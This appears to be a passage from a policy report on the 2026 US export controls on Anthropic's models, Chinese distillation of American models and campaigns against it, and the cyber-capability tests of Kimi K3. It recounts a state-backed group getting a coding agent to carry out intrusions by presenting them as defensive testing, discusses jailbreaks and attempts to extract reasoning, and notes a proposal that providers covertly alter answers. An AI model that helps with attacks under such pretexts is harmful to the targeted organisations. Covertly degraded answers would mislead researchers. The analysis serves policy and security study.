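Commerce lifted the controls in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick exempted approved organisations and their foreign employees, as well as Anthropic's foreign employees, from the requirement for Mythos 5, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The organisations were American ones that run or defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 remained unavailable. Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models in a letter dated 30 June, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned the next day with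 tighter safeguards.

### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS tell one company, privately and with immediate effect, that it needs a licence for certain exports. Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. This one covered every foreigner in the world, a breadth that Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* called unprecedented.

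Lutnick cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The second, section 744.22 of the export regulations, allows BIS to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Officials feared such use, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. That fear is a reason to keep Fable 5 from a Chinese intelligence agency, but it does not explain why a civilian user such as a hospital in Lyon should need a licence.

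The regulations define a foreign person as anyone who is neither a U.S. citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, and any organisation not incorporated in the United States. A French doctoral student in California on a student visa is therefore a foreign person, but a French colleague with a green card is not. Under the deemed-export rule, releasing controlled technology to the student counts as exporting it to France.

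It is hard to say what counts as a "release". Sending Fable 5's weights to a company abroad would hand over the whole model, but when someone uses it over the internet, the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that such use is probably not a release. BIS explained in 2016 that merely having potential access to a technology is not a release, because it doesn't reveal how the technology works. The bureau's opinions on cloud services from 2009, 2011 and 2014 support this reading, as does the remote access bill that the House passed in January, since Congress would hardly need to grant BIS a power the bureau already had.

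Commerce could reply that the risk of distillation makes access to a model equivalent to its release. Harvard Law Review compares distillation to reverse-engineering ordinary software. Programmers write source code, and computers run a translated version called object code. An engineer can slowly and imperfectly reconstruct something like the source code from the object code, yet the regulations expressly exclude object code from the deemed-export rule. If that reconstruction does not count as a release, it is hard to see why distillation should.

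Rozenshtein also considers treating the model's answers as the exports. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item, and working attack code might qualify. This theory supports a ban on dangerous answers, but it would justify a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters could not stop those answers, and the two sides disagreed about whether they could. Lutnick's letter also named the models and did not mention particular kinds of answer.

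No court settled the matter while the order was in force. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority. Lutnick withdrew the order a week later, which left little for a judge to overturn. BIS's November rule on rented computing power avoided the question by requiring licences for the chips. That approach looks legally safer, but it would not have worked against Fable 5, which ran on chips already in place.

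### The earlier attempt, 4E091

The Biden administration had tried to control models in a different way. Its Diffusion Rule of January 2025, better known for its chip quotas, added an entry called 4E091 to the list of controlled items. The entry covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. BIS treated the amount of computation as a reasonable proxy for a model's capability, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. On a single H100 at full speed, reaching the threshold would take

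10^26 ÷ (989 × 10^12) ≈ 1.01 × 10^11 seconds,

or about 28 million chip-hours. DeepSeek reported a tenth of that for V3. Real training runs take longer, because chips spend much of their time below full speed.

Exporting such weights to any country required a licence, with an exception for American and allied companies that stored them in secure facilities outside the arms-embargoed countries. BIS also claimed authority over weights trained abroad on advanced chips subject to U.S. controls.

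4E091 did not restrict the use of models through apps and programming interfaces. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote in the preamble that it wanted people around the world to keep using even the most advanced models this way. It was concerned with where weight files were stored, because a stolen file can be copied and sent anywhere at once. The June order reversed this approach by requiring a licence even for a foreigner who only wanted answers from Fable 5.

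Open weights were exempt, in line with BIS's general practice of not licensing published information. AGORA's copy of the regulatory text, *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), shows that the bureau's guidelines for data centres also were not to prevent "intentional publication of model weights, data, or code." An American developer therefore needed a licence to send a powerful closed model's weights to one customer in Brazil, but not to post the same weights online for everybody. *The Open Weight Paradox* argues that exemptions like this made the control largely symbolic.

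A further exemption, which matters more at parity, covered closed models that were less powerful than the best open-weight model, even if their training had exceeded 10^26 operations, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. The 10^26 threshold stayed fixed, but each better open model raised the level of capability at which the control began to apply. At Epoch AI's average lag for open models in 2026, a new closed model would have stayed under control for only about four months. If open models drew level with closed ones, the control would cover no models, even without being repealed. The law firm mentions no condition that the open model be American, so a Chinese release would presumably have had the same effect.

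This was a sensible design, since a licence cannot protect a capability that anyone can download. It was never tested, because the Trump administration chose not to enforce the Diffusion Rule. BIS formally removed 4E091 in the November 2026 rule, as Morrison Foerster notes. The entry was still in the regulations when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, but it would not have helped him, because it did not cover people who used a model through its developer's service.

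### Voluntary review or licensing

Ten days before the letter, on 2 June, President Trump had signed a much less strict executive order. According to Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, it told national security agencies to build a classified test of models' cyber abilities, and then a framework for developers with unreleased models. Under the framework, developers could ask whether a model was capable enough to qualify and give the government early access to it for up to 30 days. Section 3(c) states that nothing in the order authorises "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting", according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*.

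OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was an early test of how voluntary the arrangement would be. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that on 26 June, under pressure from the administration, OpenAI confirmed it would release the model first to a limited number of government-vetted organisations. The company called this a "short-term step" and expected a wider release within weeks.

The administration finished the framework in early August and previewed it to executives from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that open-weight models were exempt, though officials were considering whether to include them. The White House did not plan to publish the framework, according to Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free*, and in early November The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release details. Under the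 exemption, the government reviews models that a developer could still switch off after release, but not open-weight models, which nobody can recall.

Several writers concluded that the United States now licenses frontier models in all but name. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) made the argument on the day of OpenAI's announcement, and Lee's *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (2026) followed three days later. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* reached the same conclusion in October, after the framework was complete. Developers may decline a review, but all of them now know that Commerce can take a product off the market in an evening. Sacks's own account that Anthropic turned down a request and the export order followed supports this reading.

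For a developer deciding whether to cooperate, the critics are more accurate in describing the process as licensing, even though licensing normally means a legal duty to ask first and there isn't one here. A developer that released a model without review would break no law, and it would have a good case in court if Commerce then sent it a letter like the one Anthropic received. But few companies would give up weeks of revenue from their best model to test that case.

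Actual licensing might suit developers better, because they would know the rules. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had argued days before the letter that the government should be able to block a model that outside assessors found unacceptably dangerous, as long as there were safeguards against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Mayer Brown suggests a smaller step within existing law, in which BIS could publish a temporary classification for models with certain technical characteristics, so every developer would at least know what worries the government.

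### What the order did to allies

Woodward and Rogoyski, two academics at the University of Surrey, examined the order from the perspective of countries without a frontier developer. The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power for frontier AI, and all 50 of the top-ranked general-purpose models come from those two countries. Businesses and government users in allied countries lost Fable 5 without notice and usually had no claim under their contracts. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight.

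Britain can do little about this with money alone. It has strong researchers, a respected AI Security Institute and a £2 billion plan to expand public computing twentyfold by 2030. But its Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, while a single frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that Britain can afford to run and test good models but can't by itself secure continued access to American ones. They see its remaining exposure as mainly a diplomatic problem.

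Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that allied governments negotiate standing assurances from Washington, as countries do for energy and defence supplies, with published criteria for any restriction, consultation beforehand and exemptions for allies. They say organisations that run critical services should have at least two suppliers and a fallback open-weight model, keep its weights on their own machines, and regularly practise switching to it. They estimate that computing capacity for this fallback would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars per country, compared with billions to train a frontier model. They also want neighbouring countries to pool their computing capacity and maintain basic security, since most break-ins still exploit unpatched software and weak passwords.

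They advise Washington to publish its criteria and preserve access for allied cyber defenders when it cuts off everyone else. Lutnick's letter of 26 June did something similar, but only for American organisations.

Woodward and Rogoyski would prefer the two suppliers to be in different producing countries. The only producing countries are the United States and China, so one supplier would be Chinese. The fallback would probably be Chinese too, because the best open-weight models are. An order meant to keep American capability away from China thus gives allies a reason to depend on Chinese models. That dependence is also politically risky, because Beijing could stop its developers from publishing the next generation. Weights that a country has already downloaded would still work, but Moonshot recommends running a model as large as its Kimi K3 on 64 or more AI chips.

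Giving allies assurances costs less than giving them computers, but allies may not trust the assurances. For years the United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal. It stopped in 2000 but kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis, and Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance. Woodward and Rogoyski accept that the June 2026 order is a single case and that access returned within weeks. They still expect a repeat, because governments tend to reuse a tool once they have shown it works.

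### The security case, with and without an American lead

The best evidence in favour of such an order is an earlier case in which Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its coding agent to break into about 30 organisations, in September 2025. The hackers got the model to cooperate by presenting the work as defensive testing, and it carried out an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded, and nobody outside Anthropic has verified the account. Even so, the group it describes is almost exactly the kind of user that section 744.22 is about, and it got help from an American model without ever having the weights.

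Suspending access is a reasonable precaution if a much stronger model turns out to have a serious jailbreak. The developer can repair the safeguards in the meantime and restore access later, which is impossible with published weights. Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, adds that export controls have always applied to software and intangible technology, and that a frontier model is the kind of dual-use capability they are meant to govern.

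American models were also better at hacking that summer. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3, which came out a month after the order, never achieved full control of the target program in 41 tasks, while the best closed models did so in an average of 20. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, which is roughly what a jailbreak does. A foreign intelligence service could therefore have gained some hacking ability from a jailbroken Fable 5 that it could not get from a model it could download. How much it could have gained depends on the jailbreak, and the government and Anthropic never publicly agreed about that.

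A ban by nationality is a crude way to deny it that gain. Spies can evade the ban by opening accounts under false names or through an American front company, while honest foreign users obey it. The order also locked out Anthropic's foreign researchers for two weeks, and Rozenshtein pointed out that some of them might have been needed to fix the safeguards. CEPA argued that the shutdown hurt network defenders and helped Chinese competitors.

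If a Chinese developer had already published the weights of a model as good as Fable 5 at finding and exploiting software flaws, Chinese military intelligence could run it in China with its safeguards removed. Criminals and smaller states could rent chips to run it or pay a hosting company. An order against Fable 5 would not keep the capability from any of them, and would burden only Anthropic and its customers. It could also make attacks harder to spot. Anthropic caught the 2025 campaign because the hackers were using its service, and it would have seen nothing if they had been running a downloaded model on their own machines.

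An order could still be useful if the American model were ahead only in one dangerous ability, such as designing pathogens. It would also have some effect if the equal Chinese model were closed, because people the Chinese developer turned away could not use the American model instead. Testing before release depends less on a lead, because defenders benefit from knowing what a new model can do even if rivals have a similar one.

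4E091 had compared each closed model with the best open one, which allowed for the control becoming pointless. Lutnick's letter contained no such comparison and applied "until further notice", so at parity it would have stayed in force until an official withdrew it.

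## Efforts to stop Chinese developers training on American models' outputs

Anyone who can query an American model can use its answers to train another model, a practice called distillation. The June 2026 order barred all foreigners from access, but most efforts against distillation are narrower. American developers try to find and block the customers who are collecting training data, while Congress and federal agencies look for ways to punish the companies behind them.

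### How distillation works

A developer prepares prompts that call for a skill its own model, the student, should learn. It sends them to a stronger model, the teacher, removes the bad answers and trains the student on the rest. In November 2024, for example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 bilingual examples for training Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, according to Reuters. Another Chinese team collected eight answers to each question from an OpenAI model and corrected the weaker ones by hand, according to Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese research details distillation for military use*.

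During training, the developer adjusts the student's weights to make the teacher's answers more probable. In symbols, training minimises

L = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

where x is the prompt, yₜ is the t-th token (a word or part of a word) of the teacher's answer, and p is the probability that the student gives to that token after everything before it. Epoch AI considers "distillation" an inaccurate name for this. In the original technique, the student also learns from the teacher's probabilities for all the tokens it could have written, which closed services do not reveal in full.

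Distillers especially want the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Anthropic tested how much this reasoning helps by training student models on the output of Claude Opus 4.8. 许 (2026), in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, reports that the student scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, the software-fixing test, when trained on the full reasoning and 71.8% when trained on only summaries.

*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS, describes developers also using the teacher to remove errors from training data and to grade the student's own attempts at a problem. Grades matter in reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and training reinforces the successful ones. A sum can be checked without a strong grader, but one is needed to check that a program still works after someone has rewritten it in another language.

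Training on another model's outputs transfers some skills much better than others. Epoch AI compares DeepSeek-R1 with smaller Qwen2.5-based models trained on its outputs, using two mathematics tests (AIME and the easier MATH) and a science test (GPQA). Scores are in percent.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
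| Student | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Student | 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

The smallest student model loses 13 points on MATH but 51 on AIME. Small students also tend to be worse at recalling facts. Epoch AI adds that reasoning across many kinds of task usually takes large-scale reinforcement learning, so a developer still has to build the practice environments and pay for the computing. Anthropic argues that distilled models are also unlikely to keep the original's safeguards against helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

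### Permission, contracts and fraud

Most distillation is routine. According to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), the developers of 2026's frontier models use it widely in the later stages of training, often to make a small, cheap version of their own large model. OpenAI offers customers tools for distillation. Some developers of open-weight models also let others train on their models' outputs. According to Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox*, the American company Thinking Machines used data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to begin fine-tuning its model Inkling, and could legally do so.

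A customer who trains a competing model on Claude's or GPT's answers without permission usually breaks the provider's terms of service. Toner (2026) described this as a contractual violation in Senate testimony. The provider can close the account or sue, but breaking a contract is not in itself a crime. Anthropic also does not sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, so an engineer in Shanghai who uses it through a reseller breaks Anthropic's rules regardless of what they use it for.

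The U.S. government mainly objects to organised collection, in which a company uses false identities and intermediaries to gather models' answers in bulk. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes "adversarial" from authorised distillation in *Adversarial Distillation* (2026). CNAS uses "adversarial" more narrowly, for unauthorised extraction that serves a foreign adversary or companies under its jurisdiction, so a French company that did the same thing would not count.

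According to a summary by bayesiansapien (2026), Nathan Lambert, who works on open models at the Allen Institute for AI, objects in *The Distillation Panic* that the term "distillation attack" lumps a standard technique together with fraud and jailbreaking. He worries that laws resulting from this framing will hit American companies that build on Chinese models.

### The accusations and the evidence

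On 8 September 2026 three U.S. agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. Their advisory to American companies, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), describes resellers called "transfer stations" that hide where requests come from, premium subscriptions that whole teams share, and software that switches to another route when a provider blocks one.

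The advisory lists the models and skills that the companies allegedly copied, but some of the dates are odd. It includes GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek allegedly used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1, even though OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after both came out. The agencies may have meant later updates of V3 and R1.

The agencies also repeated an accusation that Moonshot used Fable 5 to build Kimi K3. A senior White House official had made the same accusation in July, according to Johnson (2026) in *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today*, thinks Fable 5 probably had no effect on K3 because of the timing. Anthropic had switched Fable 5 off from 12 June to 1 July, and K3 came out about a month after the shutdown began. The agencies may have intelligence that they cannot publish,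 but Moonshot had little time to collect Fable 5's answers and train on them.

The most detailed public figures come from Anthropic. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) described three campaigns that together used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026) reports that, in a letter to senators dated 10 June, the company accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of a larger campaign that used almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June.

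| Company accused | Exchanges with Claude | Main skills sought |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading answers |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | agents, coding, computer vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding agents, tool use |
| Alibaba | over 28.8 million | agents, software engineering, long tasks |

Anthropic identified the February campaigns from internet addresses, payment patterns and data attached to the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

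The Alibaba figures show why such campaigns are hard to detect. Spread evenly over 45 days and 25,000 accounts, 28.8 million exchanges come to about 26 per account per day, which an ordinary programmer could easily exceed. Only the pattern across accounts reveals the campaign, and resellers make that pattern harder to see by mixing a distiller's requests with those of customers who just want help with translation or code.

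Other American developers have reported similar activity. Google described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at its model's reasoning, according to CNAS. In 2024 Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's service, according to Just Security.

*China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October 2026 report from SCSP, another Washington think tank, gives totals of at least 44.8 million exchanges and about 49,000 accounts. SCSP got these totals by adding up Anthropic's own numbers, so they do not confirm Anthropic's claims. SCSP warns that nobody has independently verified the numbers and that they cover different periods.

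Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, corporate disclosures, job advertisements and government documents for an article in November 2026. In one of the papers, Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. In another, from February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the delivery company Meituan had GPT-4o plan how several AI agents should divide programming work, then used the plans to train a smaller model.

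These documents are good evidence that Chinese researchers and companies distil American models openly. They provide little evidence about fraud, and they cannot show how much the practice contributed to models such as K3. Reuters also found no order from Beijing to copy American models. A policy package that eight Chinese agencies published in January encourages distillation in general, as a cheap way to bring AI into factories.

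### China's defence

U.S. Commerce Department officials raised the matter with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July. The Chinese side called distillation a standard technique and said it was open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments, according to Reuters.

China's Commerce Ministry publicly responded to the September advisory the next day. According to Chen and Li (2026) in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, published in the state-run Global Times, the ministry called distillation a neutral practice that developers everywhere use, including American ones. It promised countermeasures if Washington used the issue as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. Chen and Li also complain that the agencies published no evidence.

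The ministry is right that the technique is standard, as the advisory also says, but this does not address the charge about fake accounts. The comparison with American companies is also weaker in cases like Inkling, where the Chinese developer allowed the use. But the complaint about evidence has some merit, because outsiders cannot check Anthropic's logs or the agencies' intelligence.

### How much of China's progress it explains

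The advisory calls distillation the core of the six companies' development strategy. A U.S. official told Reuters that the U.S. government sees it as the main reason the gap between Chinese and American models has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, saying it was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

CNAS argues that companies in such a competitive market would not go to this trouble unless distillation helped. It also points to the volume of data. Lambert estimated that the first 16 million exchanges contained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens, while Epoch AI put all the worked examples used to fine-tune DeepSeek-R1 at 6.4 billion. These arguments make it likely that distillation helps, but even a large collection can add little if the student model has already learned most of what is in it.

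In the best estimate so far, Epoch AI guesses from patchy evidence that distillation lets a developer reach broadly similar abilities with several times less computing power. It doubts that the reduction is as large as tenfold, which is roughly the leading American companies' advantage in computing power. If Epoch AI is right, distillation could explain much, but not all, of how Chinese developers kept up with so few chips.

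Some people who know the training methods well think even that is too much. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, accepts that a stronger model's outputs give a student model an excellent start in reasoning but denies that they are the main driver of Chinese progress. Lambert says the examples are most useful when a model enters a new field, such as research-level physics, and that a long process of filtering and reinforcement learning follows. Imitation accounts for a smaller share of the result as developers put more work into that later stage, and the strongest model is often not the best teacher.

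The size of the effect also differs between companies. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Lambert considers DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges too few to matter for its next model, but sees much broader use by Moonshot and MiniMax.

A proper test would train the same Chinese model twice, with and without the American models' outputs. CNAS notes that analysts have neither the model nor the data, and that the two runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Benchmark scores are also inconclusive. Chinese models do better on software and science than on abstract puzzles, which could mean that their developers copied the skills easiest to copy, or that they worked hardest on the skills customers pay for.

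The public evidence therefore supports calling distillation one important cause. The claim that it is the main cause rests largely on how much data the companies collected, which measures their effort rather than what they gained.

### Blocking distillers

American developers have tightened their identity checks, especially on accounts for education, start-ups and security research, which distillers often exploited. They also ban accounts they catch distilling. Anthropic has closed tens of thousands, some within two hours of an attack starting, according to 许. Most developers also hide at least part of their models' reasoning.

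Distillers found ways to extract the reasoning, so Anthropic added more barriers in 2026. Users with API accounts created after 31 August cannot edit earlier parts of a conversation with its newest models. Older models cannot read the newer ones' reasoning. Two stages of automatic filters screen for attempts to extract it. Since 24 September, Anthropic has charged for requests that its most accurate filters block, which makes repeated attempts expensive.

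Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) says early evidence suggests that these methods cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%. This is the company's own estimate and covers only its service, and a distiller it shuts out can turn to a less protected competitor. That competitor may be slow to object, since distillers are paying customers. Anthropic says it gave up meaningful revenue from trillions of tokens.

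Sharing warnings between companies would help, because each sees only part of a campaign. When a customer uses Claude through Amazon's cloud, Amazon sees the requests but promises not to share them with the model's developer. Several American developers exchange information about distillers, which Bloomberg called a "rare collaboration", according to Fudan University. But company lawyers worry about antitrust law and the Stored Communications Act, which limits the disclosure of customers' messages and records. CNAS wants the government to confirm that companies may share account details and hashes of suspicious prompts. A hash is a short code calculated from a text, so two companies could find out that they had received the same prompt without showing each other what it said.

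In a memo of 23 April, the White House promised to share intelligence with the companies. The memo's author, Michael Kratsios, also suggested that the abilities of distilled models might not hold up as detection improves, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Under a bipartisan bill from October, the National Institute of Standards and Technology would write guidance for companies, according to Johnson's *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (2026).

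### Punishing the companies behind them

Existing law covers fraud better than it covers distillation. Using false credentials may count as wire fraud or violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, according to CNAS, and selling them may also be a crime. Export controls do not currently cover unauthorised distillation (Osmonbekov, 2026). Even with a good case, a prosecutor still has to reach a defendant abroad. When Microsoft sued the operators of a service that resold stolen access to OpenAI's models, the defendants it named were in Hong Kong, Vietnam, Iran and Britain.

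The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act would use export controls and sanctions against foreign companies that extract American models' capabilities, according to the Center for Data Innovation. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in April 2026. 何 (2026) reports in *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* that critics say the bill relies too heavily on terms of service. A company can rewrite its terms at any time, so it would in effect help decide which conduct brings federal sanctions. The critics want sanctions to require both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction, and they want a public summary of the evidence against each company on the bill's proposed list of offenders.

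CNAS proposes going further, with an emergency order under which the president could forbid American companies to serve named developers and, if the copying continued, cut those developers off from the U.S. financial system. The ban on service would add little in Anthropic's case, since Anthropic already refuses Chinese customers and the distillers use other names to get access. The financial sanctions could hurt a company with foreign investors or customers, but would also invite the countermeasures that Beijing has promised. By mid-October 2026, Washington had put no Chinese developer on its trade blacklist over distillation, according to Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*.

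### The delay at Z.ai

So far, American developers' own safeguards seem to have hindered distillation more than the government's threats have. The main evidence is that Z.ai missed its November release of GLM-5.5, a delay that a person familiar with the matter attributed partly to better safeguards, according to The Business Times. The company had still hoped to finish the model by the end of the year.

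This is the closest thing to a test of what happens when a Chinese developer loses some of its access to American models, and it suggests that Z.ai did depend on their outputs. The evidence is weak because only one anonymous person blamed the delay on lost access, and only "partly". GLM-5.5 also has about four times as many parameters as the model behind GLM-5.4, which could explain the delay by itself.

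A late model also doesn't mean that its developer has permanently lost ability. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that cutting off access to American models' outputs would be a temporary setback, because China would develop its own industry for producing training data. It predicts that independent companies would be hurt most, since large companies such as ByteDance and Xiaomi already have plenty of data from their own products. Z.ai is independent, so its delay fits the prediction but doesn't show how long the setback will last.

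### Costs to outside researchers

A research group testing a model can look much like a distiller, because it may send thousands of similar prompts, ask the model to explain its reasoning and store every answer. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that each common method of collecting reasoning also has harmless uses, which makes detection difficult.

Anthropic's filters wrongly block fewer than one request in 1,000, according to 许. If the errors were spread evenly, a group that sent 100,000 requests would have fewer than 100 wrongly blocked. But the errors probably fall most heavily on people who study reasoning, because they ask for what the filters protect. These researchers also pay for the blocked requests.

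The ban on editing conversations also hinders researchers, who use such edits in experiments, for example by altering one step to see whether the model's later answers depend on it. Anthropic warns that software that rewrites earlier turns may need changes. Stricter identity checks add paperwork for students and small groups without the backing of a well-known institution, and researchers in China have no permitted commercial access to Claude.

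The three agencies recommend that providers "subtly alter responses" for suspected distillers, which would harm science more than any other measure. Researchers can see and report a refusal, but a group wrongly suspected of distillation could unknowingly publish measurements of a deliberately degraded model, and other researchers could not reproduce them. Providers could avoid this by registering research accounts and promising them unaltered answers. 何 reports that, in the debate over the House bill, experts have asked for explicit protection of safety research and open-source development.

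### If Chinese models draw level by other means

Blocking distillation preserves an American lead only while Chinese developers need American models' outputs to keep up. A developer that depends on distillation has to wait for a new model, collect its outputs and train on them. By then the original developer has made further progress, which is why Epoch AI thinks distillation can help a follower catch up but not overtake. Lasting parity would therefore suggest that Chinese developers had other sources of progress, and blocking distillation would do little to restore the American lead.

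Chinese developers would also have other models' outputs to train on. Once one of them has a model as good as the American ones, it can use that model to generate training data. If it publishes the weights, everyone else can do the same. Lambert suspects open models may be easier to distil from because developers can modify them freely.

At parity, American developers would still have commercial reasons to stop competitors from copying their work, and the barriers could protect a lead in a specific area, such as physics or finding software flaws. But American developers would have as much to learn from Chinese models as Chinese developers would from American ones. Sanctions that treated unauthorised copying as a national security threat would then give Beijing a precedent for restricting what Americans may do with Chinese models.

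## Kimi K3 and the regulation of open-weight models

The June 2026 order and the barriers against distillation both rely on a company's ability to refuse service. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, no company has that ability. The strongest open-weight model of mid-2026 was Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI announced on 16 July. Customers could use it immediately through Moonshot's service, and the company planned to publish the weights by 27 July.

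### Kimi K3 on general tests

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than any earlier open-weight model. It is a "mixture of experts", a network divided into many parts, only a few of which process each token. K3 uses 16 of its 896 experts at a time, or an estimated 50 billion parameters, according to *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works*. This makes each answer cheaper to produce, but whoever runs the model still needs enough memory for all 2.8 trillion parameters.

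Moonshot AI conceded in its announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), that the model trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall, but said it beat the other models tested. Artificial Analysis also placed K3 third, behind the same two models. K3 came second to Fable 5 on AA-Briefcase, a test of office work by AI agents, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). Axios reported that K3 beat both American models in the evaluator Arena's tests of front-end coding, which means building web pages and other things users see.

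At least one of Moonshot's comparisons probably understates Fable 5's performance. Anthropic's safeguards pass some requests to a weaker model, and in one coding test this happened on 35% of the tasks. Moonshot disclosed this in a footnote. It also admitted a "noticeable gap in user experience" and warned that K3 may make unexpected decisions when a user's instructions are unclear.

Moonshot charges $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for K3, close to the price of Anthropic's mid-tier models, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). K3's main attraction for companies and governments is control rather than price, because they can run and modify it on their own machines.

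Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, which take up 1.56 terabytes, on 27 July. They are free for most users. But a business that sells access to models must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot if it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million in any 12 months, according to Willison (2026), *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*.

### The joint cyber assessment

Four days before the weights came out, the British and American testing institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They used two main tests. The first, ExploitBench, contains 41 flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, and scores a model on how far it gets with each. The last stage is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The second test, "The Last Ones", is a simulated company network of about 20 machines.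 Taking over the network requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ExploitBench score (%) | 24 | 32 | 76 |
| Full code execution, out of 41 tasks | not given | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average network step reached, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Network attacks completed, out of 10 | not given | 1 | 6 and 7 (best two) |

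The American models' average of 76% comes from ThreatCluster's *Scmp Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed*, a summary of a newspaper report on the assessment. Until then, GLM-5.2 had been the most capable open-weight model for cyber work. CAISI had earlier given it 21% on ExploitBench, so differences of a few points may mean little, but the gap between K3 and the American models is much larger than that.

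UK AISI and CAISI called the results preliminary. The way Moonshot hosted K3 limited which tests they could run, and K3's overall cyber rating rests on ExploitBench alone. The American models would give ordinary customers less help than the table suggests if their safeguards were on. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. The simulated network was easier to attack than a real one because it had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and it was built with a path to the goal.

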